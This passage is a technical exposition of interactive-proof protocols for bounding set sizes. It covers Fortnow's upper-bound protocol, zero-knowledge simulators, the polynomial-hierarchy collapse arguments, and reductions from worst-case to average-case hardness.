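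For the upper bound, let X be the number of members of S in the cell that contains s, counting s itself. The verifier drew s uniformly from S and chose H independently, so from the prover's point of view each of the X members is equally likely to be s. The prover is therefore right with probability 1/X at best. The average of X is

μ = 1 + (|S| − 1)/2^b.

The proof has to show that X is rarely much smaller than μ. Another member x shares a cell with s exactly when (x + s)H = 0, where the addition is bit by bit modulo 2. For two other members x and y, the strings x + s and y + s are different and neither is all zeros, so H hashes them independently. The variances therefore add up:

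Var(X) = (|S| − 1) · (2^−b − 2^−2b) < μ.

Now take any number i between 0 and μ. Either X is at most i, or the prover's chance of guessing right is below 1/i. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability that X is at most i, so

Pr[verifier accepts] ≤ Pr[X ≤ i] + 1/i ≤ μ/(μ − i)² + 1/i.

Aiello and Hastad make the two terms equal by setting i = 2μ/(3 + √5), or about 0.382μ. The terms then sum to (3 + √5)/μ, and replacing μ with the slightly smaller (|S| − 1)/2^b gives the bound above.

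With b = 15, a set of 2^10 members passes with probability at least 0.969. A set of 2^20 members has 33 members in the cell on average, and by the formula it passes with probability at most 0.164.

The true figure is much lower, and counting the prover's replies is enough to show it. Fix H. The prover's reply depends only on the hint, and there are 2^b possible hints, so the prover has at most 2^b different replies. Each reply is correct for one member of S at most. Since every member is equally likely to be s,

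Pr[verifier accepts] ≤ 2^b/|S|,

which is 1/32, or 0.031, for 2^20 members. A prover who picks its replies at random does no better, because it is only mixing fixed strategies that all obey the bound. The argument works for any hash function. The randomness of H matters only when the claim is true, because it then keeps other members out of the cell that contains s.

The set upper-bound protocol is therefore as reliable as the set lower-bound protocol, with an error of at most 1/32 in each direction. Taking the majority vote of eleven runs again reduces the chance of error to less than one in two million, provided the verifier has eleven independent secret members.

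Fortnow's original constants are looser. He takes a number d above 7 and proves that the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − 1/d if S has at most 2^b/d members, and at most 1/d if it has more than 8d · 2^b. With b = 15, his lemma limits the chance of accepting a large set only when S has more than about 1.8 million members. It does cover the running example with b = 13 and d = 8, where the two probabilities are at least 7/8 and at most 1/8. The constants are loose partly because his bound on the variance allows for dependence between x colliding with s and x + s colliding with s. These events are independent, so he could have halved the bound.

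### How the protocol fails

A prover that knows s passes regardless of the size of S, and partial knowledge can help it almost as much. If the prover has j bits of information about s besides the hint, it can distinguish 2^(b+j) situations instead of 2^b, and the bound on its chance of passing rises to 2^(b+j)/|S|. In the running example, five leaked bits raise the bound from 1/32 to 1, so the protocol no longer proves anything.

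Using the same secret twice can easily leak that much. If the verifier hashes s with two independent matrices, the prover gets 30 bits of hints. In a set of 2^20 members, the expected number of others that fit both hints is about 0.001, so the prover can almost always name s. The eleven runs therefore need eleven separate secrets. In *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, Bogdanov and Trevisan (2006) similarly require that when protocols run one after another, the verifier's secret must be independent, given the public input, of everything the two parties have already exchanged.

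The protocol can also fail if the verifier does not draw s uniformly. Suppose S has a million members but the verifier's sampling method returns only members of one thousand-element subset. A prover who knows this passes with probability at least 0.969, because the protocol measures the size of the subset instead of the size of S. More generally, the counting argument limits the prover's chance of passing to 2^b times the probability of the most likely member, so a member that comes up four times as often as it should can loosen the bound by a factor of 4.

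A verifier can easily get an output of a circuit by running it on a random input, but some outputs may be more likely than others. Ghentiyala, Li and Stephens-Davidowitz (2025) point out in *Range avoidance, Arthur-Merlin, and TFNP* that Fortnow's protocol applies if the circuit is known to be regular, meaning that every output comes from the same number of inputs. Suppose a circuit instead has 2^21 possible inputs and sends half of them to one output and the other half to 2^20 different outputs. The set of outputs has more than a million members, but the verifier's secret member is the common output half the time. A prover who names that output whenever it is consistent with the hint passes more than half the time.

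The verifier needs to choose s uniformly only for soundness, since a biased choice can make the verifier accept a false claim that S is small. The bound on the probability of rejecting a true claim holds however s is chosen, because any fixed member of a small set is likely to be alone in its cell, and the prover can then name it.

Finally, the verifier may have no secret member of S. As explained in the first section, it cannot get one from the prover, and random search takes far too long in the running example. If S is empty, no secret member exists, so the protocol cannot prove that a formula has no solution.

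### When there is only one secret member

The verifier often gets its secret without extra work. It picks a random input r, runs a circuit C on it, and publishes the output y = C(r). Then r is a uniformly random member of the set of inputs that C sends to y, and the prover knows nothing else about it. The prover can therefore prove upper bounds on the size of this set. Bogdanov and Trevisan use this to estimate how often a circuit produces outputs that come from unusually many inputs.

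But the verifier gets only one secret member for each output. To get another, it would have to run C on fresh inputs until y came up again, which could take exponentially many attempts. The verifier therefore cannot repeat the protocol on the same set or widen a narrow gap by using tuples, which need several independent members of that set.

Bogdanov and Trevisan handle the narrow gap by using fewer cells and letting the prover give more than one answer. Suppose the prover claims that S has at most N members. The verifier uses about N/k cells, so the cell containing s should hold about k members of S, and the prover sends a list of all of them. The verifier accepts if the list has at most (1 + ε/3)k strings, includes s, and contains only members of S. The last check needs a membership test, which here means running C.

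They set k to about 9/(δε²) and prove that the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − δ if S has at most N members, and at most 1 − ε/6 + δ if it has at least (1 + ε)N. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the list has about 900,000 strings and the two bounds are 0.999 and 0.984. The second bound can be improved to about 0.94, because the lists for all the cells together contain at most about 1.033N strings and so cover at most 94 percent of a set of 1.1N members.

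The hash function must also have a stronger property than pairwise independence. An honest prover needs the cell containing s to hold close to k members, and the spread of that number depends on how likely any two other members are to both land in the same cell as s. Bogdanov and Trevisan therefore use a function under which the hash values of any three distinct strings are independent.

A single run is unlikely to catch a false claim, so the verifier checks many sets at once, each with its own secret member. A prover who makes false claims about t of them goes uncaught with probability at most (1 − ε/9)^t. For ε = 0.1, this is about a third when t = 100 and one in 70,000 when t = 1,000. A prover can therefore make a few dozen false claims and go uncaught, and Bogdanov and Trevisan arrange their argument so that false claims about a few dozen of very many sets make little difference.

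### Comparing two sets

Fortnow combined the two protocols to show that one set is much larger than another when the verifier knows neither size. The verifier needs a membership test for the larger set, S₁, and a secret random member of the smaller one, S₂.

Suppose the prover claims that S₁ has at least 2^20 times as many members as S₂, and the verifier wants to reject if the two sets are the same size. The prover chooses a number m. The verifier runs the set lower-bound protocol on S₁ with 2^m cells and the set upper-bound protocol on S₂ with 2^(m−10) cells, and accepts if both succeed.

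If S₁ has 2^40 members and S₂ has 2^20, the prover can choose m = 35. Each protocol then fails with probability at most 1/32, so the verifier accepts with probability at least 15/16. If both sets have 2^30 members, the prover passes the lower-bound protocol with probability at most 2^(30−m) and the upper-bound protocol with probability at most 2^(m−40). The first probability is at most 1/32 when m is 35 or more, and the second is at most 1/32 when m is 35 or less, so the prover has at most a 1/32 chance of passing both, whatever m it chooses.

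The verifier can let an untrusted prover set the threshold m because raising m helps the prover on S₂ and hurts it on S₁ by the same factor. Fortnow's version has a parameter n and almost always accepts if S₁ is at least 2^(4n+1) times as large as S₂. If S₁ is at most 2^(n−4) times as large, the prover's chance of passing shrinks exponentially as n grows.

### Zero knowledge and simulators

Fortnow developed these protocols to study zero-knowledge proofs, in which the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, who introduced such proofs, made this idea precise with a simulator. A simulator is a fast randomized program that outputs complete transcripts of the proof, including the verifier's coin flips, without any help from the prover. If these transcripts look like real ones, the verifier could have produced everything it saw without the prover.

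A proof is perfect zero-knowledge if the simulated transcripts have exactly the same distribution as real ones whenever the statement is true. In a statistical zero-knowledge proof, the two distributions may differ by a negligible amount. In a computational zero-knowledge proof, they may differ a great deal, as long as no fast test can tell them apart.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson gave a perfect zero-knowledge proof for graph isomorphism. The prover sends a randomly relabelled copy G of one of the two graphs. The verifier picks one of the two graphs at random, and the prover must send a relabelling that turns that graph into G. If the graphs are isomorphic, the prover can always do this. If they are not, G is a copy of at most one of them, and the prover fails at least half the time.

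*Lecture 12* (Block, 2026), from a course at the University of Illinois Chicago, gives the simulator. It first picks the verifier's choice i, then relabels graph i at random to get G, and outputs G, i and the relabelling. If the graphs are isomorphic, G has the same distribution whichever graph it came from, so these transcripts have exactly the same distribution as real ones.

The definition puts no condition on what the simulator does when the statement is false. Here it still produces transcripts that would convince the verifier, which no real prover could do reliably. It can do this because it has i before it chooses G. But if the graphs are not isomorphic, G is a copy of only one of them and therefore reveals i.

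That gives a proof of non-isomorphism. The verifier runs the simulator, sends G and keeps i secret, and the prover has to name i. This is the shuffling protocol from the first section, and Fortnow shows that there is a reason for the resemblance.

The graph non-isomorphism protocol is also a case of the set upper-bound protocol. Suppose the verifier runs the simulator twenty times and sends all twenty graphs. The set S of choices that could have produced them has one member if the two input graphs are not isomorphic and 2^20 if they are. The verifier's own choices are a secret random member of S, and it asks the prover for them with b = 0, meaning a single cell and no hint. If the input graphs are isomorphic, the counting bound 2^b/|S| is 2^-20, the one-in-a-million chance found earlier.

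### Short proofs for the complement

Fortnow's theorem extends this to every problem with a perfect zero-knowledge proof. If the yes-answers have such a proof, with any number of rounds, the no-answers have an ordinary interactive proof with only two messages.

Suppose a prover wants to show that the answer for a certain input is no. The new verifier runs the simulator, which would almost certainly produce a valid, accepting transcript if the answer were yes. If the transcript is invalid or ends in rejection, the verifier accepts the prover's claim immediately. Otherwise it keeps the transcript's coins r secret and sends the prover the conversation up to some reply by the original prover.

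- R₁ contains the coin strings that are consistent with the original verifier's messages so far. The new verifier can test membership by running the original verifier on a given string.
- R₂ contains the coin strings that the simulator could output together with this conversation, including the last reply, in a valid transcript that ends in acceptance.

If the answer is yes, the two sets are about the same size. The original prover chose its replies without seeing the coins, so a reply rules out few of the coin strings that were still possible, and nearly all of those strings lead to acceptance.

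If the answer is no, R₂ must be much smaller than R₁ in at least one round. Otherwise a cheating prover could fool the original verifier by running the simulator until it produced a transcript that matched the conversation so far, then copying the next reply. The verifier's real coins would often remain among those that lead to acceptance. Fortnow calculates that this prover's chance of success falls by at most a factor of 2^(5n+1) per round, where n is the length of the input, so over k rounds it would succeed with probability at least 2^(−5kn−k)/4. But he first repeats the original proof in parallel until its soundness error is at most 2^(−6kn), which is smaller than that probability, so such a prover cannot exist.

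The new prover therefore points to a round in which R₁ is much larger than R₂ and proves this using the comparison protocol, with r as the secret member of R₂. If the answer is yes, the new prover's claim is false. In that case r has the distribution of real coins, and Fortnow takes it to be a random member of R₂. If the answer is no, the simulator's coins may have any distribution, but the claim is true and the protocol does not need r to be uniform to accept it.

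To reduce the number of messages, the verifier first runs the simulator k³ times and cuts off k² of the transcripts at each round. The prover picks one transcript to work with. This leaves a constant number of messages, and results of Goldwasser and Sipser and of Babai reduce that number to two.

Fortnow's theorem is evidence that the hardest problems in NP have no perfect zero-knowledge proofs, since such proofs would give short proofs for all of coNP, which few researchers expect to exist. Computational zero-knowledge is much less restrictive. If one-way functions exist, every interactive proof has a computational zero-knowledge version.

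### Short proofs for the problem itself

Soon after Fortnow's result, Aiello and Hastad proved a companion theorem: if a problem's yes-answers have a statistical zero-knowledge proof with any number of rounds, they also have an interactive proof with only two messages. Here the prover shows that the simulator behaves like a real exchange, whereas in Fortnow's proof it shows that the simulator does not.

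Aiello and Hastad think of a simulated transcript as a conversation between a virtual prover and a virtual verifier. One program produces both sides, so the virtual prover's replies can depend on coins that a real prover would not see. They call this cheating and measure it for each reply y by

log₂ Pr[y | conversation so far, r] − log₂ Pr[y | conversation so far],

where r is the virtual verifier's coin string. Adding this up over all the replies, along with a similar term for any bias in r itself, gives the total amount of cheating in a transcript, in bits.

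If the answer is yes and the proof is perfect zero-knowledge, the sum is zero, because a real prover's replies depend only on the conversation. If the answer is no, the sum must be large on average. Its terms cancel to leave log₂(Q/R), where Q is the probability that the simulator produces a particular transcript, and R is the probability that the same transcript arises when the real verifier faces a prover that copies the simulator's replies but sees only the conversation.

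Suppose the simulator always produces accepting transcripts. Their Q-probabilities then add up to 1, but soundness limits the sum of their R-probabilities to the original proof's error, say 2^−1000. The average of log₂(Q/R) is smallest when Q is the same multiple of R for every transcript, so the simulator must cheat by at least 1,000 bits on average. In practice the verifier also runs the simulator many times and rejects if any transcript is invalid or rejecting.

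The verifier can estimate the amount of cheating because each probability in the formula is a ratio of two set sizes. For example, Pr[y | conversation so far, r] is the number of the simulator's coin strings that lead to the conversation, r and y, divided by the number that lead to the conversation and r. The verifier has both of the resources it needs to estimate these sizes. It can test whether a coin string belongs to one of the sets by running the simulator on it, and any coin string it has just used itself is a secret random member of the sets defined by the resulting transcript.

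To show that there is little cheating, the prover has to show that the probabilities given r are not too high and that the probabilities without r are not too low. Each probability is a ratio, so the first task takes an upper bound on the numerator and a lower bound on the denominator, and the second takes the reverse.

The verifier averages these estimates over many transcripts. If the simulator uses q coins and the original proof has d messages, the verifier needs fewer than 12q²d size claims in total. An honest prover leaves a margin of a factor of 240q²d in each claim, so all the claims pass with probability at least 19/20. With q = 10,000 and d = 10, this margin is about 38 bits per set. A dishonest prover who misstates a size by a factor of 128 in its own favour fails the test of that claim with probability at least 19/20.

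Crude estimates are enough because they only have to distinguish no cheating from a great deal of it. The margins grow with the logarithms of q and d. When the answer is no, repeating the original proof makes the amount of cheating grow in proportion to n for every message, so it exceeds the margins once the inputs are long enough.

Aiello and Hastad explain that their protocol is much more complicated than Fortnow's because it has to prove that the answer is yes. The prover must convince the verifier that the simulator is honest almost everywhere, which no single example can show. To prove that the answer is no, as in Fortnow's protocol, the prover needs to find only a few places where the simulator cheats.

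Their method also proves Fortnow's theorem, though less efficiently, if the upper-bound and lower-bound protocols are swapped throughout. Håstad (1993) reports in *Perfect zero knowledge in AM ∩ co-AM* that researchers had found an error in Fortnow's published proof, which left Aiello and Håstad's proof as the only one in print for both theorems.

Håstad also warns against using the same simulated conversation for both an upper-bound and a lower-bound protocol, because their guarantees then no longer hold. He avoids the problem by running many copies of the original proof in parallel. The probabilities then depend almost entirely on the round, so the prover can state them in advance and the verifier can check each with a different conversation.

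Together, the two theorems put every problem with a statistical zero-knowledge proof, and its complement, in AM. They do not extend to computational zero-knowledge because, as Aiello and Hastad note, the virtual prover in such a proof cheats even when the answer is yes. Fast tests cannot detect this cheating, but measuring set sizes with the help of an unlimited prover would reveal it.

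## Why large sets have short proofs and small sets probably do not

The set upper-bound protocol needs a secret random member of the set. There is strong evidence that no protocol with a constant number of messages can use a membership test instead and still work for every set. Such a protocol would give short proofs that logical formulas have no solution, and most researchers believe that those proofs do not exist.

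### Padding a formula

Take a logical formula φ with n variables, each 0 or 1. Let S be the set of all pairs (x, y) in which x is an assignment that satisfies φ and y is any string of m bits. The verifier can test membership quickly by evaluating φ on x and ignoring y, which is only padding. Every solution of φ contributes 2^m pairs, so

|S| = 2^m · (number of solutions of φ).

S is therefore empty if φ has no solution and has at least 2^m members if φ has one.

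Suppose there is a protocol for proving smallness that works for every set with a membership test. The verifier accepts sets of at most N members and rejects sets of at least g · N members, where g is the gap. To show that φ has no solution, a prover can use this protocol on S, with m large enough that 2^m is at least g · N. If φ has no solution, S is empty and the verifier accepts, but even one solution gives S at least g · N members, so the verifier rejects.

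Widening the gap between the two sizes does not get around this, because each extra bit of padding doubles the larger size. With 1,000 variables and 999,000 bits of padding, S is a set of million-bit strings that either is empty or has at least 2^999,000 members. The argument stops working only when the larger set fills a sizeable share of all strings. If the formula has n variables, a single solution makes S a 2^−n fraction of all strings, so guaranteeing a share of about one in a million limits the formula to about 20 variables. Anyone can check whether such a formula has a solution by trying all million assignments, and the verifier could detect a set that dense by random sampling.

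A small change makes the set nonempty even when φ has no solution, and also reproduces the running example. This matters because the empty set may look like a special case, since it has no members for the verifier to hold in secret. Let φ have 79 variables, and let S contain 100-bit strings made up of a flag bit, an assignment x and 20 bits of padding y. If the flag is 1, the string belongs to S when x satisfies φ. If the flag is 0, it belongs to S when x and the first ten bits of y are all zeros. S then has exactly 2^10 members if φ has no solution and more than 2^20 if φ has one.

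The verifier can easily list the members of S with flag 0, but drawing a uniformly random member of S is probably hard. If φ has a solution, more than 99.9 percent of the members have flag 1 and contain a solution, so a fast way to draw random members would also solve φ quickly. If the verifier drew its secret only from the flag-0 members, its sampling would be biased, and the prover would pass whether or not φ had a solution.

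The same construction is not an obstacle to the set lower-bound protocol. A proof that S has 2^20 members shows that φ has a solution, which the prover could also show by sending the solution.

### What short proofs of unsatisfiability would imply

Deciding whether a formula has no solution is one of the hardest problems in coNP, because a fast program can turn any instance of any coNP problem into a formula that has no solution exactly when the answer is yes. A constant-message protocol for proving that a set is small would therefore put all of coNP in AM. Zachos, Boppana and Håstad (1987) proved in *Does co-NP have short interactive proofs?* that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level.

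The polynomial hierarchy sorts problems into levels by the fixed number of alternating "there is" and "for every" conditions that come before a quick check. NP (one "there is") and coNP (one "for every") form the first level. The question behind Sipser's certificate is on the second level, because it is whether there are eleven matrices such that every member of a set is separated. If the hierarchy collapsed to the second level, any question with three or more alternating conditions could be rewritten with two.

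Babai and Moran derive the theorem in a few lines from their result that any public-coin proof with a constant number of messages can be reduced to two messages. A second-level question has the form "Is there a y such that for every z a quick check passes?" The prover can send y, which leaves a coNP claim about that y. By assumption, this claim has a public-coin proof in which the verifier sends coins and the prover replies. The whole proof then has three messages, beginning with y.

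The verifier can then send its coins first, and the prover can send y along with its reply, but this lets the prover choose y after seeing the coins. Suppose y has 1,000 bits and the verifier repeats the coNP proof in parallel until its error is below 2^−2000, for which about 23,600 copies are enough. If the claim is false, each of the 2^1000 possible strings y lets the prover succeed with probability below 2^−2000, so the probability that any of them does is below 2^−1000. Every second-level question of the form "there is a y such that for every z" would therefore have an AM proof.

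Babai and Moran also show how to put every AM problem in the opposite form, "for every, there is", by adapting Clemens Lautemann's argument about ordinary randomized computation. Suppose an AM proof uses 1,000 coins and errs with probability at most 2^−20, and call a coin string good if the prover has a convincing reply to it. The question becomes whether, for every list of 51 strings u₁, …, u₅₁, there is a string v such that all 51 strings v + uᵢ are good, where addition is bit by bit modulo 2.

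- If the original answer is yes, a random v makes any particular one of the 51 strings bad with probability at most 2^−20. The chance that at least one is bad is far below 1, so a suitable v exists for every list.
- If the answer is no, a fixed v works for a random list with probability at most 2^−1020. There are only 2^1000 choices of v, so some list defeats them all.

Together, these steps would turn any "there is, for every" question into a "for every, there is" question, and negating both questions gives the reverse swap. In a question of the form "there is, for every, there is", swapping the last two conditions would put two "there is" conditions side by side. These would merge into one, leaving two conditions. Longer questions would shrink in the same way.

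Bun uses the theorem to argue that graph isomorphism is probably not among the hardest problems in NP. If it were, non-isomorphism would be among the hardest in coNP. Since non-isomorphism has an AM proof, all of coNP would then be in AM, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

#### How strong the evidence is

The theorem shows that a general short proof of smallness would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. It does not prove that such proofs are impossible, because nobody has ruled out a collapse. If P = NP, every problem in the hierarchy is easy, and so is counting within a constant factor with random coins. Babai and Moran point out that a proof that coNP is not contained in AM would also show that NP and coNP differ, which is a famous open problem. Still, Haitner, Mahmoody-Ghidary and Xiao (2009), in *A constant-round public-coin protocol for sampling with size, and applications*,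 write that researchers widely believe the hierarchy does not collapse, especially not to a low level.

As a second piece of evidence, Babai and Moran cite an oracle, constructed by Fortnow and Sipser, for which AM does not contain coNP when every machine can consult it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because with the same oracle, even proofs with a polynomial number of messages do not cover coNP. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues later proved in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* that, without an oracle, such proofs cover the entire polynomial hierarchy.

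Their algebraic approach also lets a prover certify the exact number of solutions of a formula with n variables in about n rounds, but the prover has to sum over all 2^n assignments. According to Haitner and colleagues, as of 2009 nobody had found a way to prove unsatisfiability in fewer rounds than the original algebraic protocol.

### A secret that is not a coin

Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion turns any private-coin proof into a public-coin one, but it does not remove the set upper-bound protocol's need for a secret member of the set. That member comes from outside the protocol, not from the verifier's coins.

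In the conversion, the prover shows that many of the verifier's coin strings would have led to acceptance. This is informative because the verifier knows the total number of coin strings. In the set upper-bound protocol, the verifier starts with a pair (s, H), where s is the secret member and H is the 1,500-bit random matrix. There are |S| · 2^1500 such pairs, so the total depends on |S|, the number in dispute.

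In the running example, if S has 2^10 members, there are 2^1510 pairs and the prover can name s for nearly all of them. If S has 2^20 members, the prover can name s for at most one pair in 32, but there are 2^1520 pairs, so it succeeds on nearly 2^1515. The number of successful pairs is about 32 times as large when S is the larger set, so a proof that this number is large would be evidence that S is large, not small.

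The difficulty disappears if the verifier generates s from its own coins. Suppose a public circuit f turns 60 random bits r into a uniformly random member f(r) of S. The verifier then uses 60 + 1,500 = 1,560 coins and knows that there are 2^1560 coin strings. At least 31/32 of them lead to acceptance if S has 2^10 members, and at most 1/32 do if S has 2^20. The conversion now applies and produces a public-coin proof that S is small.

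Suppose a constant-message protocol let an unlimited prover help the verifier obtain a secret member of any set that has a membership test. However the prover behaved, the verifier would either reject or end up with a nearly uniform member unknown to the prover. Running this protocol on the flagged set above, followed by the set upper-bound protocol, would give an interactive proof that φ has no solution. The verifier's only secrets would be its coins, so the conversion to public coins would put coNP in AM, and the hierarchy would collapse in this case too.

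A verifier that starts with a secret can also lose it. Haitner and colleagues describe how this happens when the verifier runs a randomized program whose questions the prover answers. For the first batch of questions, the verifier's own coins serve as secret members, as in Bogdanov and Trevisan's method. If the program chooses a second batch based on the answers to the first, the prover influences which questions are in it. The first exchange may even determine the second batch completely, which leaves the verifier without a secret.

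### Sets that a public circuit samples evenly

When a public circuit f samples S evenly, there is a more direct public proof than the general conversion. Haitner and colleagues explain it for functions that send exactly k inputs to every output. The total number of inputs is fixed, so the fewer outputs there are, the more inputs each one has. Proving that S is small therefore reduces to proving that the set of inputs leading to a given output is large, which the set lower-bound protocol can do.

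Let f take 60-bit inputs. If S has 2^10 members, each comes from 2^50 inputs, and if S has 2^20 members, each comes from 2^40.

1. The verifier draws a random input r and computes y = f(r). It sends y to the prover, along with a random matrix H with 60 rows and 45 columns and a random 45-bit target z.
2. The prover replies with a 60-bit string r′.
3. The verifier accepts if f(r′) = y and r′H = z.

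There are 2^45 cells, so the bounds are the same as before. The verifier accepts with probability at least 31/32 if S has 2^10 members and at most 1/32 if it has 2^20. The verifier can even reveal r. The prover already knows f and y, so it knows every input that leads to y, and learning r doesn't help it predict which cell the target will pick out.

For example, the function that applies a relabelling to a fixed graph is even, because each distinct copy comes from the same number of relabellings, which is the number of symmetries of the graph. A prover can therefore show in public that a graph has few distinct copies by showing that it has many symmetries.

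The prover can also show in public that S is large by running the set lower-bound protocol on S, with an input r as the witness that f(r) belongs to S. A public circuit that samples a set evenly therefore lets the prover show either that the set is large or that it is small, with no secrets. A membership test supports only claims that a set is large, and a secret random member supports only claims that it is small. Nobody knows how to build an evenly sampling circuit for the padded sets without first solving the formula, so this method does not cover them.

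### When the circuit is uneven

Suppose some outputs of f come from many more inputs than others. The protocol still accepts true claims of smallness. Write q(y) for the number of inputs that lead to y. A random input leads to y with probability q(y)/2^60, and an honest prover then fails with probability at most 2^45/q(y). Multiplying the two cancels q(y) and leaves 2^−15 for each output. Summing over all outputs gives

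Pr[verifier rejects] ≤ |S| · 2^−15,

which is 1/32 for 2^10 members, however unevenly f spreads its inputs.

An output is heavy if at least 2^40 inputs map to it. There are at most 2^20 heavy outputs, because f has only 2^60 inputs. If y is not heavy, the prover passes with probability below 1/32. A prover making a false claim therefore passes with probability at most 1/32 plus the probability that a random run of f gives a heavy output.

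So if the prover can pass with probability 31/32, heavy outputs must account for at least 15/16 of the runs. This guarantees that at most about a million outputs cover nearly all of the runs, but it barely limits the size of S. The remaining sixteenth of the inputs, 2^56 of them, could all lead to different rare outputs, and S would then have more than 2^56 members.

More careful protocols cannot remove this limit for every circuit, because padding works here too. Let f take an assignment x and an m-bit string y. If x satisfies φ, f outputs a 1 followed by y, and otherwise it outputs m + 1 zeros. A circuit for f is easy to write down, and it has one output if φ has no solution and at least 2^m outputs if φ has one. A constant-message protocol that could prove that any given circuit has few outputs would therefore again put coNP in AM.

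Since φ may have only one solution among 2^n assignments, nearly every run of this circuit gives zeros in both cases. A verifier that considers only typical runs therefore cannot tell the cases apart. The public-coin protocol of Haitner and colleagues for uneven functions has a similar restriction. It gives the verifier a good estimate of how many inputs share an output with a nearly random input, but does not guarantee one for an input that someone chooses.

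### Proving that the complement is large

If S is small, its complement, the set of all k-bit strings outside S, is large. The prover can therefore try to prove that S is small, without any circuit, by running the set lower-bound protocol on the complement. The verifier can test membership in the complement if it can test membership in S without a witness. The method fails if testing membership in S needs a witness, because a prover who supplies no witness for a string may be hiding one.

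Even with a suitable test, the complements are nearly the same size. In the running example they have 2^100 − 2^10 and 2^100 − 2^20 members, which differ by about one part in 2^80. Using tuples can widen any gap, but widening this one to a factor of 2 would require tuples of about 8 × 10^23 strings.

The cost depends on the density of S, that is, its share of all strings. Suppose the verifier must accept at density ε and reject at density 2ε. For tuples of t strings, the ratio between the sizes of the two complements is

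((1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε))^t,

which is about e^(εt) when ε is small. A ratio of 2 needs t to be about 0.7/ε, and a ratio of 1,024 needs about 6.9/ε. With ε = 0.001, tuples of 100 strings give a ratio of only 1.1, and it takes 6,922 strings to reach 1,024. The verifier has to test every string in the tuple, because a cheating prover may need to slip in only a few members of S. Eleven runs, which bring the error below about one in two million, take roughly 76,000 tests.

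The verifier could distinguish a density of 0.001 from one of 0.002 without a prover, with similar effort. If it draws 170,000 random strings, it expects 170 members of S at the lower density and 340 at the higher. A threshold of 245 separates the two cases with an error probability below one in two million in each direction. The prover's help only reduces the number of tests by a factor of a little more than 2. At a density of one in a billion, both methods need tens of billions of tests or more.

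Babai and Moran's lower-bound protocol shows why hashing helps so little in proving that a set is small. When a set contains a fixed fraction of all strings, the protocol uses no hash function. The verifier draws random strings, the prover gives witnesses for those that belong to the set, and the verifier counts them. The protocol hashes only sparse sets, mapping them to shorter strings until they are dense enough to sample. The complement of a small set S already contains nearly all strings, so the prover has no rare strings to find for the verifier. The rare strings are the members of S, which a prover who claims that S is small has no reason to point out.

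## 1993 to 2013: bounding a set from above without a secret member

Probably no short protocol for proving that a set is small works on every set with a membership test. From the 1990s on, however, complexity theorists needed upper bounds on the sizes of particular sets to answer a question about cryptography.

### Hard in the worst case, hard on average

If NP problems are hard, every fast program fails on some instances, but those instances could be rare. Cryptography needs one-way functions, which must be hard to invert on random inputs. Holenstein and Künzler (2018) ask in *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* whether the worst-case hardness of NP implies that one-way functions exist, or at least that some NP problem is hard on instances that a fast program can generate.

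A function can be hard to invert in the worst case but easy to invert on average. Let f take a logical formula and an assignment, and output the formula with a flag that is 1 if the assignment satisfies it. Anyone who could invert f on every output could decide whether any given formula has a satisfying assignment. But a program that tries a thousand random assignments, looking for one that gives the right flag, fails on fewer than one random output in a thousand.

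To show that worst-case hardness is enough, one would look for a reduction, a fast randomized program that decides an NP-complete problem L (one of the hardest problems in NP) by querying an oracle that solves some other problem on average. The oracle may give wrong answers on a small share of instances. A non-adaptive reduction fixes all its queries before receiving any answers, while an adaptive one can choose later queries based on earlier answers.

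The negative results all begin with a protocol in which the verifier runs the reduction on a string w and a prover answers the queries in place of the oracle. The reduction then outputs that w is not in L. If the verifier could trust the answers, this would be a short interactive proof for a coNP-complete problem, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. A reduction that allows such a proof is therefore unlikely to exist.

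The prover can support a yes answer with a witness, but it can also falsely answer no. The verifier therefore needs an upper bound on the number of queries whose true answer is no.

### A trusted count

In 1993, Feigenbaum and Fortnow found a way to get this bound for random self-reductions, which decide one instance of L by querying random instances of L. Suppose 30 percent of n-bit strings are in L, and a reduction makes ten queries, each uniformly distributed over n-bit strings, and is right with probability at least 2/3.

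The verifier runs the reduction a million times on w and sends the prover all the coins. The prover answers every query and supplies witnesses for the yes-answers. At each of the ten query positions, about 300,000 of the million queries should be in L. The verifier rejects if the prover supplies fewer than 297,500 witnesses for any position.

By Hoeffding's inequality, all ten true counts lie between 297,500 and 302,500 with probability above 0.9999. The prover can then hide at most 5,000 members of L per position, which spoils at most 50,000 runs, or 5 percent. If w is in L, about two thirds of the runs would reach the right verdict with honest answers, so more than 60 percent still do, and a majority vote shows that the claim is false.

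The verifier cannot compute the 30 percent figure itself, so Feigenbaum and Fortnow supply it as advice, a short trusted string that is the same for all inputs of a given length. A random self-reduction for an NP-complete problem would therefore put coNP in a version of AM with advice. Holenstein and Künzler explain that this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its third level, a somewhat weaker consequence than a collapse to the second.

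Their argument also covers reductions to a different NP problem, if the distribution of the queries depends only on the length of w. If the distribution changes with w, one advice string cannot hold the right fraction for all 2^n inputs.

### Hiding queries among random strings

Bogdanov and Trevisan extended the result to every non-adaptive reduction from an NP-complete problem to a problem that is hard on average. For simplicity, suppose the average-case problem's inputs are uniformly random n-bit strings and the advice gives the fraction whose answer is yes.

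The protocol separates the reduction's queries into heavy and light ones. With a threshold of 8, a string is heavy if the reduction asks about it more than eight times as often as a uniform draw would produce it. Fewer than an eighth of all strings can be heavy, because the query probabilities add up to 1. If the reduction tolerates an oracle that errs on an eighth of all strings, the verifier can answer no to every heavy query.

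The verifier can disguise light queries by mixing them with uniform strings. Suppose it mixes 100,000 of the reduction's queries with 800,000 uniform strings, in random order. Any light string in the mixture is at least as likely to have come from the uniform draws as from the reduction. A prover who hides 5,000 yes-answers among the light queries must therefore expect to hide at least 5,000 among the uniform strings too. The advice gives the expected number of yes-answers among the uniform strings, and the standard deviation is at most 447, so the verifier can easily detect the shortfall.

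The verifier can tell heavy queries from light ones only if it knows how many of the reduction's coin strings lead to a given query. To estimate this number, it runs the reduction many times and sends the prover only one query from each run. The coins from each run, which it keeps secret, are a random member of the set of strings that lead to that run's query, so Fortnow's upper-bound protocol applies.

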